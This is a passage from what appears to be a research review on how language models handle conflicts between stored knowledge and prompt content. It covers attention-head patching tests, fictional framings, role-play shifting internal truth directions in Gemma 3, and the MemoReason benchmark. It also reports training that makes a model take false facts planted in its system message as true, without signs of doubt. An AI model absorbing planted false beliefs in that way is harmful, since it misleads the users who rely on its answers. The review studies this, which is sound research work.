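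The fourth test does not support that description. Moving L0H0's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But the corresponding rise was larger, at 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Quirke concludes that the output carries broad information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add. This is plausible because L0H0 is in the first layer, where a head can only combine information about individual tokens and their positions.

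Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads for which restoring the output during the prompt repaired most of the damage. None of them transferred an operation to another prompt. The effects were close to zero, in the wrong direction, or no larger than in the controls.

These failures don't rule out a head that carries an operation. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 questions per task. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect an effect known to exist. The method succeeded when the target prompt left the operation unstated, raising the success rate on comparisons from 26.7% to 80%, but failed when the prompt specified a different operation. It may therefore be too weak to override a clear instruction in these models.

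The study provides no direct evidence about knowledge conflicts, because it used factual questions only as a control. But the evidence on conflict heads has the same gap, since it comes mainly from removing or boosting heads. A similar test could use one prompt in which a model accepts that the capital of Poland is London, and another in which it rejects the claim that the capital of Kenya is Oslo. Researchers would move a context head's output from the first prompt to the second. If the model then answers "Oslo", the head carries a general signal to trust the prompt, whereas if it answers "London", the head carries only the copied word.

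Minder and colleagues found a direction that works across many questions, so a general signal can exist in the residual stream. This signal may come from many heads together rather than from a single one.

### Four kinds of fictional framing

Chat models also receive many prompts that contain deliberately false statements, for example when a user is writing a novel, playing a game or asking what would happen if something were different. The table separates four cases that are easy to confuse.

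| Framing | Invented example | Does the model have a stored rival answer? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "Paris is in Italy." | Yes, and the two answers compete to describe the real world |
| Instruction to pretend | "Pretend that Paris is in Italy." | Yes, but the instruction says which answer to use |
| Story | Characters travel from Rome to Paris without leaving Italy | Yes, though one answer is right in the story and the other in reality |
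| Invented world | "Morvale is the capital of Zandria." | No |

The first three are knowledge conflicts, but the right answer differs between them. A model that says "France" after a false claim is correcting a mistake, but after an instruction to pretend, it is failing to follow the instruction. After a story, the right answer depends on whether the question is about the story or the real city.

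The last case involves no conflict, because memory heads have no stored capital to promote. To name Morvale, the model only needs to find the answer in the prompt. Good performance on invented worlds is therefore evidence that a model can read a passage, but not that it can set aside what it knows.

Well-known fiction needs separate treatment from new inventions. A prompt that moves Hogwarts to Italy contradicts something the model has probably stored, even though the school does not exist. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates statements about newly invented things from statements about fictional things that probably appeared in the model's training data, including words from Dothraki and Na'vi. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also test well-known fictional names, such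 as Hogwarts, separately from new inventions, such as the "Ondari River".

The only direct evidence on conflict heads under an instruction to pretend comes from GPT-2 small. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* replaced "Redefine" with "Pretend the following is true", and the important heads continued to favour the same answers. This is little evidence about chat models, because GPT-2 small was not trained to follow instructions. The prompt also still ends by repeating the false sentence, so the model can give the requested answer by copying even if the word "pretend" has no effect. A more informative test would be to ask a chat model to pretend that Google developed the iPhone, and then ask who developed it in reality. Copying would give the wrong answer, so the model could succeed only by distinguishing the pretence from the stored fact.

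### Role-play and stories inside a chat model

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) finds that language models represent the difference between real events and fantasy more clearly than earlier work had suggested, which gives some reason to expect that they can keep the two apart. But a conversation can also change which statements a model appears to represent internally as true.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers and recorded the model's internal vectors as it read each one. They then looked for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. The margin

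$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

compares the two groups, where $\phi$ is an answer's score along this direction, $a_i^{+}$ is the right answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the wrong one. A positive margin means that right answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that wrong answers do.

In the first test, the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and to give the opposite of each real answer. Its accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. The simplest explanation is that the direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore looked for a new direction that separated right from wrong answers both with and without the opposite-day instruction.

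Even this more robust direction reversed during role-play. The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the assistant's replies. In one, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. In the other, it discussed its own consciousness. Afterwards, wrong answers to questions about the conversation's topic scored higher than right ones, while scores on general science questions hardly changed. In a scripted conversation where two models argued for and against being conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the speaker.

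Stories had a much smaller effect. The scores barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model with Gemma's name that became conscious, but still much less than in the role-play conversation on nearly the same topic. The similar topic makes this last comparison the most useful, though the story and the conversation differ in many other ways. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, without a deeper change in its knowledge.

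Model size may matter too, since the changes were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version. Pandere and colleagues studied the 4-billion-parameter version, so their results may not show what role-play does to conflict heads in larger models. The researchers also found that adding the same direction to the model's activity could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A multiplier that makes a head restore the stored answer at the start of a chat could also fail later.

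The experiment doesn't show how the changes happen. The researchers measured the vectors after supplying the answer, so the direction may not affect which answer the model chooses. They also did not look at which attention heads were involved.

A model can also go along with a false statement while registering it as false. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the system message of Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. They also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words that activity would make more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were clearly more prominent when the message contained a false fact than when it contained none.

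Most of the head studies score only the answer's first token, so they would record this simply as the model following the prompt. A model that says "Google, according to the prompt" would get the same score as one that states Google as a fact.

Extra training can remove the difference. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the system message. When they tested it on new false facts, the share of replies that relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions, and the signs of falsehood in the middle layers largely disappeared. In principle, then, a chat model can either treat a statement in its prompt as a premise or accept it as true, and the two can look the same in a one-word answer.

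No known study has ranked, removed or boosted conflict heads after an instruction to pretend, after a story or during role-play in a chat model. A study could present the same false statement in each framing, then ask one question about the fiction and one about reality. If the context heads promote the false answer equally strongly for both questions, a later component must select the answer that fits the question. If they promote it only when the question is about the fiction, the framing has already affected what the heads do.

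### Real documents with invented names

In September 2026, Tighidet and colleagues published MemoReason, a benchmark that compares real and fictitious versions of the same documents. They started with 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing the names, numbers and dates, using rules to keep each version consistent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order.

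The design avoids the main problem with CofCA, which used different questions for its real and altered passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for nine tuned models. The last column shows how often a wrong answer to a reasoning question about a fictitious document matched the answer for the real document.

| Model | Real documents | Fictitious documents | Errors matching the real answer |
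|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.5% |

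Every model did worse on the fictitious documents. The averages include questions whose answers stayed the same and questions that the document did not answer. The drop was larger, between 6.5 and 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed. OLMo 3 7B Instruct had the largest drop for a single type of question, 15.7 points, on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates.

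Familiar names therefore seem to help models reason about a document even when it contains all the information they need. But a document with every name replaced is closer to an invented world than to a knowledge conflict, because little in the text points to the stored facts once the Apollo programme and its astronauts have new names. It is not surprising that the models rarely gave the original answer, and this does not rule out interference from stored facts in a real conflict.

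Tighidet and colleagues came closer to a knowledge conflict by replacing only some of the names and numbers, which attached unfamiliar facts to familiar subjects. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the document became fully fictitious. If unfamiliarity were the only difficulty, the fully fictitious documents should have been the hardest. The mixed documents may have been harder because stored facts interfered, or because they combined real and invented details in odd ways. Counting how often errors on the mixed documents match the real answers would help distinguish these explanations, because only interference should make those answers especially common.
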